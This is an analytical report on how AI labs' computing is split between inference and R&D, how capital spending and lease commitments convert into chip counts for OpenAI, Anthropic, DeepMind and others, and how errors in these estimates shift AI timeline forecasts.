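*Free users* are the clearest case of inference that brings in no money. If a lab leaves them out of its gross margin, the margin formula omits the computing they use, and subtracting the result from the total bill counts that computing as R&D. This overestimate of R&D is likely to be larger for OpenAI than for Anthropic. Sacra puts ChatGPT's audience at more than one billion people a week in August 2026, while Anthropic has focused on businesses.

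Running models to generate training data is R&D, and a lab that sorts its spending by purpose will count it that way. Anyone who sorts by the kind of work the chips do will count it as inference and so underestimate R&D spending.

Reinforcement learning, which is also largely inference, causes the same error on a larger scale. Claims about how much of the world's AI computing is now "inference" often refer to the type of work, so they can be correct and still give little information about how much computing serves users.

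*Researchers' coding agents* are harder to classify. A researcher who asks Claude to write training code uses the same model as customers, perhaps on the same servers. The work supports research, so it belongs in R&D, but a lab that divides its bill by server would record it as inference. The agents also do some work that the lab would otherwise pay engineers to do. As they take over more of it, R&D compute can rise even if the lab runs no more experiments.

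Some internal use fits neither category. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that about 950 Claude agents had used 210 million tokens over 21 hours to search biological data. This was research, but it did not help develop a model. Even at Fable 5.1's top price of $50 per million tokens, the search would have cost $10,500.

To see how much the choices matter together, suppose a lab spends $10 billion on computing, divided as follows.

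| Activity | Cost |
|---|---|
| Paying customers | $2.5 billion |
| Free users | $1.5 billion |
| Researchers' coding agents | $0.5 billion |
| Generating training data | $1.0 billion |
| Reinforcement learning | $1.5 billion |
| Pretraining and other experiments | $3.0 billion |

Sorting spending by purpose puts inference at $4 billion for paying and free users together. Using a margin that covers only paying customers would put it at $2.5 billion. Counting everything on the servers that answer requests, including requests from the lab's own researchers, would give $4.5 billion, and counting all text generation would give close to $7 billion. The R&D share of the same bill could therefore range from about 30 to 75 percent.

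### Models sold through a cloud partner

Sales through cloud companies can remove inference from a lab's accounts altogether. Suppose customers pay Microsoft $100 to use a lab's model, and answering them takes $30 of computing. Under Anthropic's arrangement, the lab reports $100 of revenue and $30 of inference. Under OpenAI's arrangement before 2026, the lab would have reported $20 of revenue and no inference, because Microsoft paid for the chips. The margin formula correctly gives each lab's own inference bill, but in the second case it leaves out the computing that customers used.

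The same choice affects revenue comparisons. Futurum Group notes that Anthropic records the full amount customers pay, so it reports higher sales than a company that records only its share.

More than 40 percent of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to Strauss and O'Reilly, and the company does not disclose how much it earns through each or pays to each. These payments can distort estimates of inference spending that subtract gross profit from revenue. A lab with $100 of revenue and $30 of inference costs has a gross margin of 70 percent. If a cloud partner keeps $10 of that revenue as a commission and the lab counts it as a direct cost, the margin falls to 60 percent and the estimate of inference spending rises to $40, although the lab ran no more inference.

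## Converting capital spending into the computing a lab can use

A lab's accounts show what it pays for computing, but not how much computing exists or how much of it other customers hold. To estimate those amounts, analysts start with the capital spending that chip buyers publish every quarter. These totals are far larger than any lab's computing bill, and analysts need several conversions to get from them to the chips that one lab can use.

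### From $770 billion to a number of chips

Epoch AI projects that capital spending by the largest cloud companies will reach about $770 billion in 2026. It also finds that this spending has grown at a fairly steady 70 percent a year, so the 2025 total was probably near $450 billion.

Some of that money has nothing to do with AI, and the companies rarely report how much. Axios' figure of nearly $700 billion for AI alone would be about 90 percent of the total, though Axios may have counted a slightly different group of companies. The share also depends on what counts as AI. Meta forecast in early 2025 that most of its capital spending that year would go to its "core business", which includes the AI systems that choose posts and ads for its users. The chips that run those systems belong in a count of the world's AI chips, but not in an estimate of the computing available for chatbots.

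Land, buildings and power also take a share of capital spending. A typical one-gigawatt site costs $38 billion upfront, according to Epoch AI. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing* reports that SpaceX built the first two clusters at its Colossus II site for $2.7 million a megawatt, roughly a quarter of the industry benchmark, which implies a benchmark of about $11 million. That is less than half the cost of the servers that fill a megawatt, so the benchmark must exclude servers. On that reading, about $11 billion of the $38 billion pays for land, buildings and power, and the other $27 billion, or 71 percent, pays for servers and the network that connects them.

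The last step is to calculate the price per H100e. A GB200, an Nvidia chip that many data centers installed in 2025, uses about 2,090 watts, including its share of the power for surrounding equipment, and counts as 2.53 H100e. A gigawatt therefore powers about 478,000 GB200s, or 1.21 million H100e, so $27 billion of equipment comes to about $22,300 per H100e.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
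| Capital spending, 2026 | Epoch AI's projection | $770 billion |
| AI only | × 0.90 | $693 billion |
| Servers and networking | × 0.71 | $492 billion |
| Chips bought | ÷ $22,300 | 22 million H100e |

Chip sales provide a check on this estimate. Epoch AI estimates that the stock of AI chips tripled in 2025 to about 20 million H100e, so about 13 million were sold that year. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, they will reach about 33 million in 2026. The large cloud companies would then buy two-thirds of them, which is plausible because smaller cloud companies, SpaceX and many others also buy chips. Treating the whole $770 billion as spending on servers would give 35 million H100e, more than the world is likely to buy.

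The estimate of 22 million is still rough. It falls to about 18 million if cooling and other overhead take a sixth of the gigawatt in Epoch AI's typical site. Using chips sold in 2026 would raise the estimate, because they do more computing per dollar than GB200s.

Growth rates are easier to compare than levels. Spending that rises 70 percent a year buys 2.2 times as much computing each year if the computing per dollar of chips grows 30 percent a year, the rate in Epoch AI's newsletter. It buys 2.5 times as much at the 49 percent in Epoch AI's data on chips, which matches the growth in sales. Either way, treating 70 percent as the growth rate of computing would substantially underestimate it.

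### Chips sold and chips running

Epoch AI's figure of 20 million H100e is for chips sold. Nvidia may record a sale when it ships a chip to a server manufacturer, before a cloud company has received and installed it. CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by the end of that year it had cut this to weeks.

Epoch AI allows for a delay of half a quarter to two quarters between when chips are sold and when they start running. This matters because sales have grown so quickly that much of the world's stock is always new. About 16 million of the 20 million H100e were running at the end of 2025 if the delay is one quarter, and 12 million if it is two.

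A constant delay has little effect on the growth rate, but a shrinking delay raises it for a while. If the whole industry's delay fell from one quarter to almost nothing within a year, running capacity would rise by an extra 25 percent with no additional sales.

Spending on buildings takes longer to add computing than spending on chips. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) describes Anthropic as securing data center space early and committing to most of the chips later, so a building leased today can take whichever chips are available when it is ready. Money spent on a site in 2026 may therefore add no computing until 2027 or later. When capital spending is rising quickly, a year's total includes a lot of construction for chips not yet ordered.

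### What peak speed leaves out

Epoch AI converts chips to H100 equivalents (H100e) by comparing their rated 8-bit operations per second. The H100 is rated at 1,979 trillion and Amazon's Trainium2 at 1,299 trillion, so a Trainium2 counts as 0.66 H100e.

Measuring computing capacity by 8-bit peak speed works reasonably well for pretraining but less well for inference, which depends more on memory. Newer systems also have faster links between chips, so dozens of chips can share one large model, and they can calculate with lower-precision numbers. The 8-bit peak speed doesn't fully reflect either improvement. Epoch AI has found that the world's inference capacity is growing faster than the total peak speed of its chips.

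A count of H100e can therefore understate the year-over-year growth in how many users the world's chips could serve. It can also understate the gain for reinforcement learning. An estimate of the largest possible pretraining run should still use peak speed, adjusted for utilization.

### How long chips last

In 2025, Alphabet and Microsoft spread the cost of their servers over six years, and Meta over five and a half. That year, Amazon cut the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five because AI technology was changing faster.

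Some critics think even a five-year depreciation period is too long. The investor Michael Burry argued in November 2025 that Nvidia's chips are out of date after two or three years, and estimated that the large cloud companies would understate their depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Nvidia replied that its customers depreciate the chips over four to six years because they stay in service that long, and that A100s sold years earlier were still in heavy use.

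An outdated chip can still earn rent, so the two sides are partly talking about different things. The accounting depends on how much customers will pay for an old chip. Customers renewed H100 contracts at the original price after two or three years, which supports the companies' position, but they did so during a shortage, and a glut could quickly lower prices.

Scarce power gives the critics a better argument. A megawatt of H100s provides about 690 H100e, while a megawatt of GB200s provides about 1,210. An owner who can't get more electricity could replace working H100s with GB200s and raise a site's computing by about three-quarters.

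Investors led by Apollo-managed funds have committed $34.5 billion to a company that buys racks of TPUs and leases them to Anthropic, whose payments over five years repay the debt, according to Epoch AI. The deal is some evidence that the chips will have a useful life of about five years. Broadcom's role limits that evidence, because Broadcom supplies the racks and has promised to step in if the payments fail. The lenders are therefore relying on Broadcom's finances as well as on the future value of the chips.

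The table compares lives of three and six years. It assumes that the cloud companies' spending on servers reaches $492 billion in 2026 after growing 70 percent a year, that each purchase takes a full year's charge at once, and that chip sales grow 2.5-fold a year.

| | Three-year life | Six-year life |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly charge on a single $100 billion purchase | $33 billion | $17 billion |
| Charge in 2026 on all servers still in use | $317 billion | $191 billion |
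| Share of all computing power ever sold that is already retired | 6% | under 1% |

Halving the servers' assumed life doubles the yearly cost of the single purchase but raises the cost of the whole fleet by about two-thirds, because most of the servers are recent and are still being depreciated under either assumption. The difference of $126 billion a year is enough to change whether a cloud company's AI business looks profitable.

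Assumptions about how long chips last have little effect on estimates of how much computing power exists, as long as sales keep growing. When sales grow 2.5-fold a year, chips more than three years old account for only about 6 percent of all the computing power ever sold. If sales leveled off, old chips would make up a much larger share of the total.

### Spending, leases and commitments

Labs barely appear in statistics on capital spending. Anthropic bought $482 million of property and equipment in the first half of 2026, according to Global Data Center Hub, about a twentieth of its compute bill. The chips it uses are on other companies' balance sheets, and those companies can borrow to buy them because Anthropic has promised to pay.

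Reports give widely different totals for those promises. Forlini's range of $542 billion to $567 billion adds $417 billion of contracts to an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion of TPU capacity for 2028 to 2031, which Anthropic left out of the table of commitments in its filing. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, counts at least $475 billion of purchases from cloud companies and as much as $750 billion with chip leases included. The most recent total, $900.9 billion, comes from EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), which covers an amendment Anthropic filed on November 10.

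| Amount | What it counts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| $265.6 billion | Minimum purchases under contract on June 30, 2026 | Global Data Center Hub |
| $321.4 billion | Leases signed by June 30 that had not started | Global Data Center Hub |
| About $245 billion | Agreements made or amended after June 30 | Global Data Center Hub |
| $542–567 billion | Contracts, plus TPU capacity for 2028–2031 | Forlini |
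| Up to $750 billion | Cloud purchases and chip leases | Kahn |
| $900.9 billion | All purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing | EconoTimes |

The first three rows add up to $832 billion, but Global Data Center Hub warns that Anthropic's measures overlap, so the sum is not a valid total. Forlini dates the $417 billion component to December 31, 2025, but Anthropic's purchase commitments and unstarted leases came to only about $105 billion on that day, so the larger figure must include contracts from 2026.

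Each of these totals covers multiple years. Of the $900.9 billion, $70.7 billion is due in the twelve months after September 30, 2026. Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, including that $70.7 billion, and almost all of the rest between 2031 and 2045. The $70.7 billion is 1.8 times the pace of Anthropic's third-quarter spending and is probably the best published guide to its minimum compute bill for the coming year.

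Some of the longer commitments may never turn into payments. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, reports that $213.8 billion of an earlier $895.4 billion total depends on conditions or can be cancelled. For example, $34.9 billion of Anthropic's deal with the cloud company Lambda ends if Lambda can't secure the lease on its building. Nearly all of the $213.8 billion falls due after September 2027, so it adds little uncertainty to the next year's figure but much more to later ones.

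Anthropic's deals with SpaceX are an extreme case. They cover as much as $120.5 billion of computing through 2029, at about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all of it. After initial periods that end in January and March 2027, either company can leave on 90 days' notice, a period that covers about $9 billion of payments. A forecaster who counts the full $120.5 billion as certain assumes that both companies will want to continue for three years.

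Dividing a spending commitment by a price per megawatt gives the capacity it buys. 22V Research's *Back Data Infrastructure / Commodities* (2026) puts recent contracts with the cloud companies Lambda and Nscale at about $16 million per megawatt a year for systems built on Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips. At that price, $70.7 billion pays for 4.4 gigawatts for a year. Parekh gives Anthropic's planned capacity as 5 gigawatts at the end of 2026 and 9.5 at the end of 2027, so its average between those dates should be above 5. The two figures are close enough to be consistent, since Anthropic's older contracts are probably cheaper. Given the shortfall, though, the company also seems likely to need to sign more contracts or spend more on short-term computing.

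22V Research also puts the rent for a megawatt of space with power but no chips at about $2 million a year. The building and power make up an eighth of the full rental price but about 29 percent of the upfront cost, because a building outlasts several generations of chips.

### When a lab leases the chips themselves

Anthropic owes $125.2 billion over five years for its own data centers, which raises a different accounting problem. Accountants often treat a lease much like a purchase when it covers most of an asset's useful life. The lab records the chips as an asset and the future payments as a debt, then counts a share of the asset's cost as an expense each year.

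In this case the yearly charge would be about $25 billion, with interest reported separately. At 9 percent interest, five equal yearly payments would be about $32 billion each, or $161 billion in total. The compute line in Anthropic's accounts could leave out about $7 billion a year that a cloud company would include in its rent. An analyst who compared that line over several years might mistake the change in how Anthropic pays for slower growth.

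The 9 percent comes from Rijo (2026), *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. Broadcom has agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion toward its chip rent, with interest added to the debt instead of paid in cash. If Anthropic borrowed the full amount at once and repaid nothing for five years, it would owe about $65 billion.

The same racks can now appear in Broadcom's sales, their owner's purchases, Anthropic's lease obligations and Broadcom's loans, but they do not appear in any large cloud company's capital spending. Using only the cloud companies' totals would miss these racks, and adding up every announcement would count them several times. Counting each rack once, when its owner buys it, avoids both errors.

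### Checking OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts against its bill

Most of these conversion steps are unnecessary when a lab discloses its electrical capacity. OpenAI reported 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI notes that no other leading lab has published such a series.

To convert power to chips, an analyst needs to know how much power each chip uses, including its share of the power used by the server and other data center equipment.

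| Chip | Watts per chip | H100e per chip | H100e per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1,453 | 1.00 | 688 |
| Nvidia GB200 | 2,090 | 2.53 | 1,211 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 871 | 0.66 | 754 |

Epoch AI infers OpenAI's mix of chips from Nvidia's sales. OpenAI mostly rents under multi-year contracts, so the chips it adds in a given year should resemble those Nvidia was selling shortly before. Excluding older A100s, this method implies about 1.48 chips of the H100's generation for every chip of the GB200's generation at the end of 2025. Together, those 2.48 chips use about 4,240 watts and provide 4.01 H100e. That is 945 H100e per megawatt, so 1,900 megawatts would support about 1.8 million H100e.

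Epoch AI's full model gives 1.74 million, with a 90 percent interval of 1.25 million to 2.19 million. It includes some A100s and allows for rounding in the 1.9 gigawatt figure and a range of delays in installing chips. It also assigns a 10 percent chance that OpenAI's figure includes cooling and other overhead, which would leave less power for chips.

OpenAI's cloud bill provides a fairly independent check on the figure of 1.74 million H100e. The company reportedly spent $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Dividing the 2025 total by 1.74 million H100e running all year gives $1.07 per H100e-hour, which seems too low because contract prices in August 2025 ranged from about $1.30 to $1.60. But OpenAI did not have all those chips for the whole year. If its spending grew at a steady rate, it was spending about $24 billion a year by the end of December, enough to pay for about 1.7 million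 H100e at $1.60 an hour.

Epoch AI's version of this calculation gives 1.64 million. The check also suggests that the 1.9 gigawatts excludes cooling. If it included cooling, OpenAI would have had just over a million H100e and paid about $2.70 an hour for each, well above contract prices. The methods agree less well for 2024, when the estimate from the bill is 506,000 H100e and the estimate from power is 384,000, though their ranges overlap.

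A fleet that size is much larger than any known training run has required. Running all 1.74 million H100e for 90 days at 30 percent of the H100's 16-bit speed would perform about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, eight times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. OpenAI's training runs are smaller because most of its chips serve customers or run experiments.

Anthropic's capacity is less certain, because the figure of 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025 comes from a memo that its rival OpenAI wrote for investors. Anthropic's chips are also harder to convert to H100 equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI estimates 1.19 million H100e, assuming that Trainium2 accounted for about half of the power, based on the size of the Indiana site that Amazon built for Anthropic. Raising the Trainium2 share from 20 to 80 percent lowers the estimate by only 15 percent, so the memo's power figure is the larger source of uncertainty.

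Anthropic's filing allows a further check on the 1.4-gigawatt estimate. Its compute expense was about $3.0 billion in the last quarter of 2025 and $3.4 billion in the first quarter of 2026, or about $12.7 billion a year at the turn of the year. For 1.19 million H100e, that is $1.22 an hour each. This is cheaper than OpenAI's rate, but Amazon's and Google's own chips cost less to rent than Nvidia's. At $1.60 an hour, the same money would pay for about 900,000 H100e, near the bottom of Epoch AI's range, so 1.4 gigawatts may be a little high.

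### Why Google's chips are not DeepMind's

Google and Meta own their chips, so estimating their total capacity is comparatively easy, but estimating how much of it their AI labs use is much harder. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world's stock, and that about 69 percent of those were running.

Alphabet, Google's parent company, has stated that its cloud business used about half of its machine learning computing in 2025. That half includes outside customers, such as Anthropic, as well as companies that pay to use DeepMind's Gemini models. The other half covers DeepMind's research and the consumer version of Gemini, but also search, ads, maps and translation. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's work takes 35 percent of the cloud half and 57 percent of the internal half:

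*3.42 million H100e running × (0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.57) ≈ 1.6 million H100e*

The two shares are mostly guesswork, and Epoch AI's range for DeepMind is 1.0 million to 2.5 million chips. Counting all 5 million chips as DeepMind's would overstate its computing about threefold.

Alphabet's spending on shared research gives weak support for Epoch AI's central estimate of DeepMind's computing. The company spent $16.8 billion on this item in 2025, mainly for AI research, which is close to OpenAI's $19 billion of research expenses. Epoch AI estimates that computing costs Google less than $1 per H100e-hour, because Google uses its own TPUs and doesn't pay a cloud company's profit margin. If half of the $16.8 billion went to computing, it would have paid for about a million H100e running all year for research alone. SemiAnalysis has estimated that DeepMind's training takes about 40 percent of Google's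 capacity, which would be about 1.4 million H100e. Adding inference to either figure would put DeepMind near or above Epoch AI's estimate.

No single price works for every company, because Google's costs are so low. A billion dollars a year buys about 70,000 H100e at the $1.60 an hour charged in Nvidia cloud contracts, and at least 114,000 at Google's internal cost.

Meta owned about 2.3 million H100e at the end of 2025, of which about 1.7 million were running. Epoch AI assigns roughly half of the running capacity to Meta Superintelligence Labs and adds about 90,000 H100e that Meta rented, which gives the lab about a million. The other half mostly ran the systems that recommend posts and ads. The evidence for an even split is a SemiAnalysis model and offhand remarks by industry analysts, so the lab's share could plausibly range from a third to four-fifths.

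### The labs' shares at the end of 2025 and since

Epoch AI published its estimates for five labs in September 2026. The last column shows each central estimate divided by the 16 million H100e that were running worldwide, assuming installation took one quarter.

| Lab | H100e in use, December 2025 | 90% interval | Share of world capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
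| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

Together the five had about 38 percent. The intervals for OpenAI and DeepMind overlap so much that either could have been first. SpaceXAI has the narrowest interval because most of its chips were at two sites in Memphis that outsiders have studied closely.

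The ranking of labs by computing has probably changed in 2026. Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 site, about 300,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2. Colossus 1 held about half of the computing SpaceXAI was using in December 2025. The deal added to Anthropic's capacity without anyone buying new chips, so a forecast based only on capital spending would miss the increase.

Outside forecasts put OpenAI and Anthropic at 5 to 6 gigawatts each by the end of 2026. If Anthropic reaches 5 gigawatts and everything it adds is as efficient as a GB200, it will have about 5.5 million H100 equivalents (H100e), more than four times its total a year earlier. On the same assumption, OpenAI would have about 6.1 million at 5.5 gigawatts. If the world's running capacity triples to 48 million H100e, the two companies will use about a quarter of it, up from 18 percent. Part of their growth would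 therefore come from using a larger share of the world's chips, and that share can't rise indefinitely.

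## How the split between categories changes AI timelines

If the leading labs can't keep taking a larger share of the world's chips, their computing power will grow more slowly, and AI may improve more slowly too. How long a slowdown would delay a given ability depends partly on whether the forecaster was extending the growth of the largest final training run, of a lab's research budget or of all the chips the lab uses, because these have grown at different speeds.

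### Which figure each forecast extends

Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020) based its forecast on the final training run. Transformative AI (TAI) is AI that would change the economy about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra estimated how many operations it would take to train such a system, mostly by comparison with the human brain, and then estimated the year in which some buyer would pay for a run that large. That year depended on how much a buyer would spend, how much computing a dollar would buy, and how quickly better methods would reduce the operations needed.

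Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) also measured AI's abilities by the largest training run, but added the effect of research. In Davidson's model, spending on chip design and training methods makes later runs more productive, and AI that automates part of this research speeds up those gains further.

In the AI 2027 forecast of April 2025, Romeo Dean expected the world's stock of AI chips to grow 2.25-fold a year. Dean expected the leading company's share of that stock to grow about 1.5-fold a year, so the company's computing power would grow 3.4-fold a year. Dean then divided that computing power among six uses.

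| Use | 2024 | 2026 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Generating training data | 20% | 20% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 6% | 35% |
| Running AI researchers | 1% | 4% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 28% | 13% |
| Monitoring | 2% | 2% | 4% |

In this scenario, the allocation shifts heavily toward experiments because, once AI does most of the research work, ideas are plentiful and the computing to test them is scarce. Dean called this allocation a best guess and the forecast of chip production an informed guess.

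Other forecasters extrapolate a measure of ability. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long skilled people take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), Whitfill, Snodin and Becker asked what would happen to the trend in time horizons if labs' compute grew more slowly. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho, Denain and colleagues combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale and found that the best models gained 0.55 points a year (95 percent interval 0.45 to 0.67). Extending that trend for three years gave a time horizon of about 17 weeks by October 2028. The calculation doesn't include compute, but the trend will continue only if its causes do, including the growth in compute.

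The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, now uses a model that combines the two approaches. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) explains that the model predicts when there will be enough effective compute for an *Automated Coder*, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Nobody knows how much effective compute that takes. The group first estimated the amount from time horizons, but it is unclear what time horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite one would be enough. In August 2026 the group added two other ways to estimate the amount, one based on how much AI speeds up engineers and the other on AI companies' revenue.

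| Forecast | Compute figure | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | Largest final run a buyer would fund | Year of transformative AI |
| Davidson, 2023 | Largest run, plus spending on research | Speed of automation |
| AI 2027 | A company's share of the world's chips, divided by use | Size of runs and research |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | Growth of a lab's compute | Time horizon |
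| Ho and colleagues | None | Benchmark ability |
| AI Futures Model, 2026 | Effective compute | Automated coding |

### How far an error moves a date

A forecaster who knows how much larger a training run has to become can work out the wait:

*years = log(how many times larger) ÷ log(growth per year)*

A *level error* puts today's figure too high or too low. If a forecaster counts a lab's whole R&D compute as its final training run, and that run really used a tenth of it, today's runs will look ten times larger than they are. If runs grow fourfold a year, every date in the forecast will be about 1.7 years too early (log 10 ÷ log 4), whether the milestone is near or far. The dates are further off when growth is slower. At 1.5-fold a year, they would be 5.7 years too early.

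An error that scales every model's estimated compute by the same factor doesn't change a forecast made relative to one of those models. If a forecaster expects an ability to need 100 times GPT-4's compute, and outsiders have overestimated every model threefold, including GPT-4, the forecast date stays the same. The same error does change the dates from Cotra's method, which compares training runs with a number derived from the brain. Errors that affect only recent models, like the overestimates of Claude's training compute, change the dates in both kinds of forecast.

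A *growth error* gets larger the further ahead a forecast looks. If a forecaster assumes that compute grows fourfold a year and it really grows threefold, a tenfold increase arrives 5 months late, a thousandfold increase 16 months late, and a hundred-thousandfold increase 26 months late. Most growth errors in this field come from using the rate for the wrong quantity. The next table collects rates from earlier in this report, all of which could be right at once.

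| Quantity | Growth per year | Years to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| Operations in the largest final runs | 5-fold | 4.3 |
| Anthropic's compute spending | 4-fold | 5.0 |
| Cost of the largest final runs | 3.5-fold | 5.5 |
| Leading company's chips in AI 2027 | 3.4-fold | 5.6 |
| Computing power of chips sold | 2.5-fold | 7.5 |
| Large cloud companies' capital spending | 1.7-fold | 13.0 |

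A forecast based on the growth of capital spending would put a training run of a given size three times as far in the future as one based on the growth of the runs themselves. A long-range forecast should start near the top of the table and move gradually toward the fifth row as the labs run out of chips to take over from other users.

### How Dean's forecast turned out

Dean's numbers are now old enough to check against the estimates in earlier sections.

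| Quantity | AI 2027, April 2025 | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| World's AI chips, end of 2025 | 18 million H100e | About 20 million sold |
| Leading company's average, 2025 | 1 million H100e | About 1.1 million (OpenAI) |
| Leading company's average, 2026 | 4 million H100e | About 3.9 million (OpenAI) |
| Largest run finished by early 2026 | 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (Grok 4) |

The OpenAI averages are midpoints between Epoch AI's figures for the start and end of 2025 and a forecast for the end of 2026. The chip forecasts were very accurate, but the forecast training run was about eight times too large, unless a lab has trained a bigger model without disclosing it. At 3.4-fold annual growth, that error equals 1.7 years of growth. It came almost entirely from how the forecast divided compute between uses. Dean allocated 40 percent of the leading company's compute in 2024 to training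 runs. Denain and Wu's estimate for OpenAI's final training runs comes to about 7 percent of its compute bill, though Dean's category may include attempts that never became a product.

The assumed split also affects how quickly research could speed up. In the scenario, computing for research experiments grows 525-fold, from about 10,000 H100e in 2024 to more than 5 million in late 2027. The company's total computing grows 60-fold, and the rest of the increase comes from raising the share used for experiments from 4 to 35 percent. If experiments already took 30 percent in 2024, which is plausible given how little went to final training runs, their share would barely rise, and computing for experiments would grow only about 70-fold.

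AI itself has progressed more slowly than the AI 2027 scenario on most measures. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that quantitative measures moved at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, and a preliminary update in July 2026 raised this to 75 percent. The scenario has full automation of coding at the start of 2027 and superintelligence at the end, about 1.7 and 2.7 years after publication. At 65 percent of the predicted pace, they would take 2.6 and 4.1 years, arriving in late 2027 and mid-2029. Full automation of coding moves by 11 months and superintelligence by 17, because an error in the growth rate delays later events more.

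### Algorithmic progress as a remainder

Most forecasts built on compute also need a figure for algorithmic progress, and nobody observes it directly. Analysts estimate how fast effective compute has grown by looking at what models can do, estimate how fast physical compute has grown, and divide:

*algorithmic progress = growth in effective compute ÷ growth in physical compute*

When algorithmic progress is estimated as the growth that physical compute doesn't explain, any error in the compute estimate causes an opposite error in the algorithmic one. Suppose effective compute has grown 15-fold a year. Algorithms contributed threefold if physical compute grew fivefold, but 7.5-fold if it grew only twofold. Both splits fit the past, and as long as physical compute keeps growing at the same rate, both give the same forecast of a thousandfold gain in about 2.6 years. A forecaster's predictions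 could therefore stay accurate for a decade despite a large error in the compute estimate.

The error matters when growth in compute slows. If compute grows 1.5-fold a year and algorithms keep improving at the rate each account estimates, effective compute grows 4.5-fold a year under the first account and 11.25-fold under the second. A thousandfold gain then takes 4.6 and 2.9 years respectively. A forecaster who overestimates past compute growth will therefore be too pessimistic about a slowdown, because they attribute to chips some progress that came from better algorithms.

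Something similar may have happened with the Claude models. Kaplan disclosed that outsiders had typically overestimated the models' training compute. If that compute grew less than outsiders thought, Anthropic's methods improved more than they thought.

### Current estimates

Earlier work by Epoch AI estimated algorithmic progress at about threefold a year. Ho and colleagues got about sixfold by using their combined scale to compare how many operations different models needed to reach the same ability. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) mentions rumors of tenfold gains inside AI companies.

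Patel and Han (2026) report a much lower estimate from an experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They collected a published training recipe and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models with combinations of them, and tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the six years, better data had the same effect as using 12 times as much compute, and better model designs had the same effect as using 3.7 times as much. Multiplied together, these gains equal a 44-fold increase in compute, or about 1.9-fold a year.

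| Estimate | Algorithmic progress per year | Years to a thousandfold gain if compute grows 1.5-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, public recipes at small scale | 1.9-fold | 6.6 |
| Earlier Epoch AI work | 3-fold | 4.6 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 3.1 |
| Rumors that Davidson mentions | 10-fold | 2.6 |

The estimates differ partly because of real disagreement and partly because they measure different things. Patel and Han could test only public methods, and their largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, a millionth of the low end of Epoch AI's estimated range for GPT-4o. Many methods help only in large runs. In Davidson's hypothetical example, a mixture of experts cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP and by a factor of four in a run of 10²⁵ FLOP.

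The choice of models can also inflate the higher estimates. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 11 times as many chip-hours to train as DeepSeek V3, which came out about five months later and performed at least as well. Comparing only those two would suggest elevenfold progress in that time, but much of the difference arose because Meta used a lot of compute for the performance it got. Comparing the most efficient model at each date gives slower progress than comparing whichever models came first.

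Davidson also shows that a lab can get the remainder wrong even if it knows exactly how much compute it used. Suppose it trained its best model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026, and matching the 2026 model with 2025 methods would have taken 10²⁶ FLOP. The lab would calculate a 3.3-fold gain from better methods (10²⁶ ÷ (3 × 10²⁵)). But some of the new methods work better in larger runs, and the lab could do the larger run only because its compute had grown. To find what the methods would have gained without that growth, the lab has to train a model with 2026 methods at the 2025 scale. If 2025 methods would have needed 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that model, the gain is 2.5-fold.

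Davidson thinks the correction is small in practice, because companies probably compare their methods every few months, and compute changes little in that time. Outsiders compare models that are years apart, so their estimates should need a larger correction.

### When a slowdown reaches the experiments

The slowdown calculation assumed that algorithms would keep improving at the same speed. This is hard to defend if labs find better methods by running experiments, because slower growth in computing leaves less computing for those experiments as well as for final training runs.

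Whitfill, Snodin and Becker assumed in their model that compute spending also drives algorithmic progress, and observed that compute and time horizons had both grown at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. From this they derived that, on a logarithmic scale, time horizons should grow in proportion to compute, so halving the growth rate of compute would halve that of time horizons. Using OpenAI's projections of its compute, they estimated that models would reach a one-month time horizon at 80 percent reliability about four years later than a simple extension of the trend suggests.

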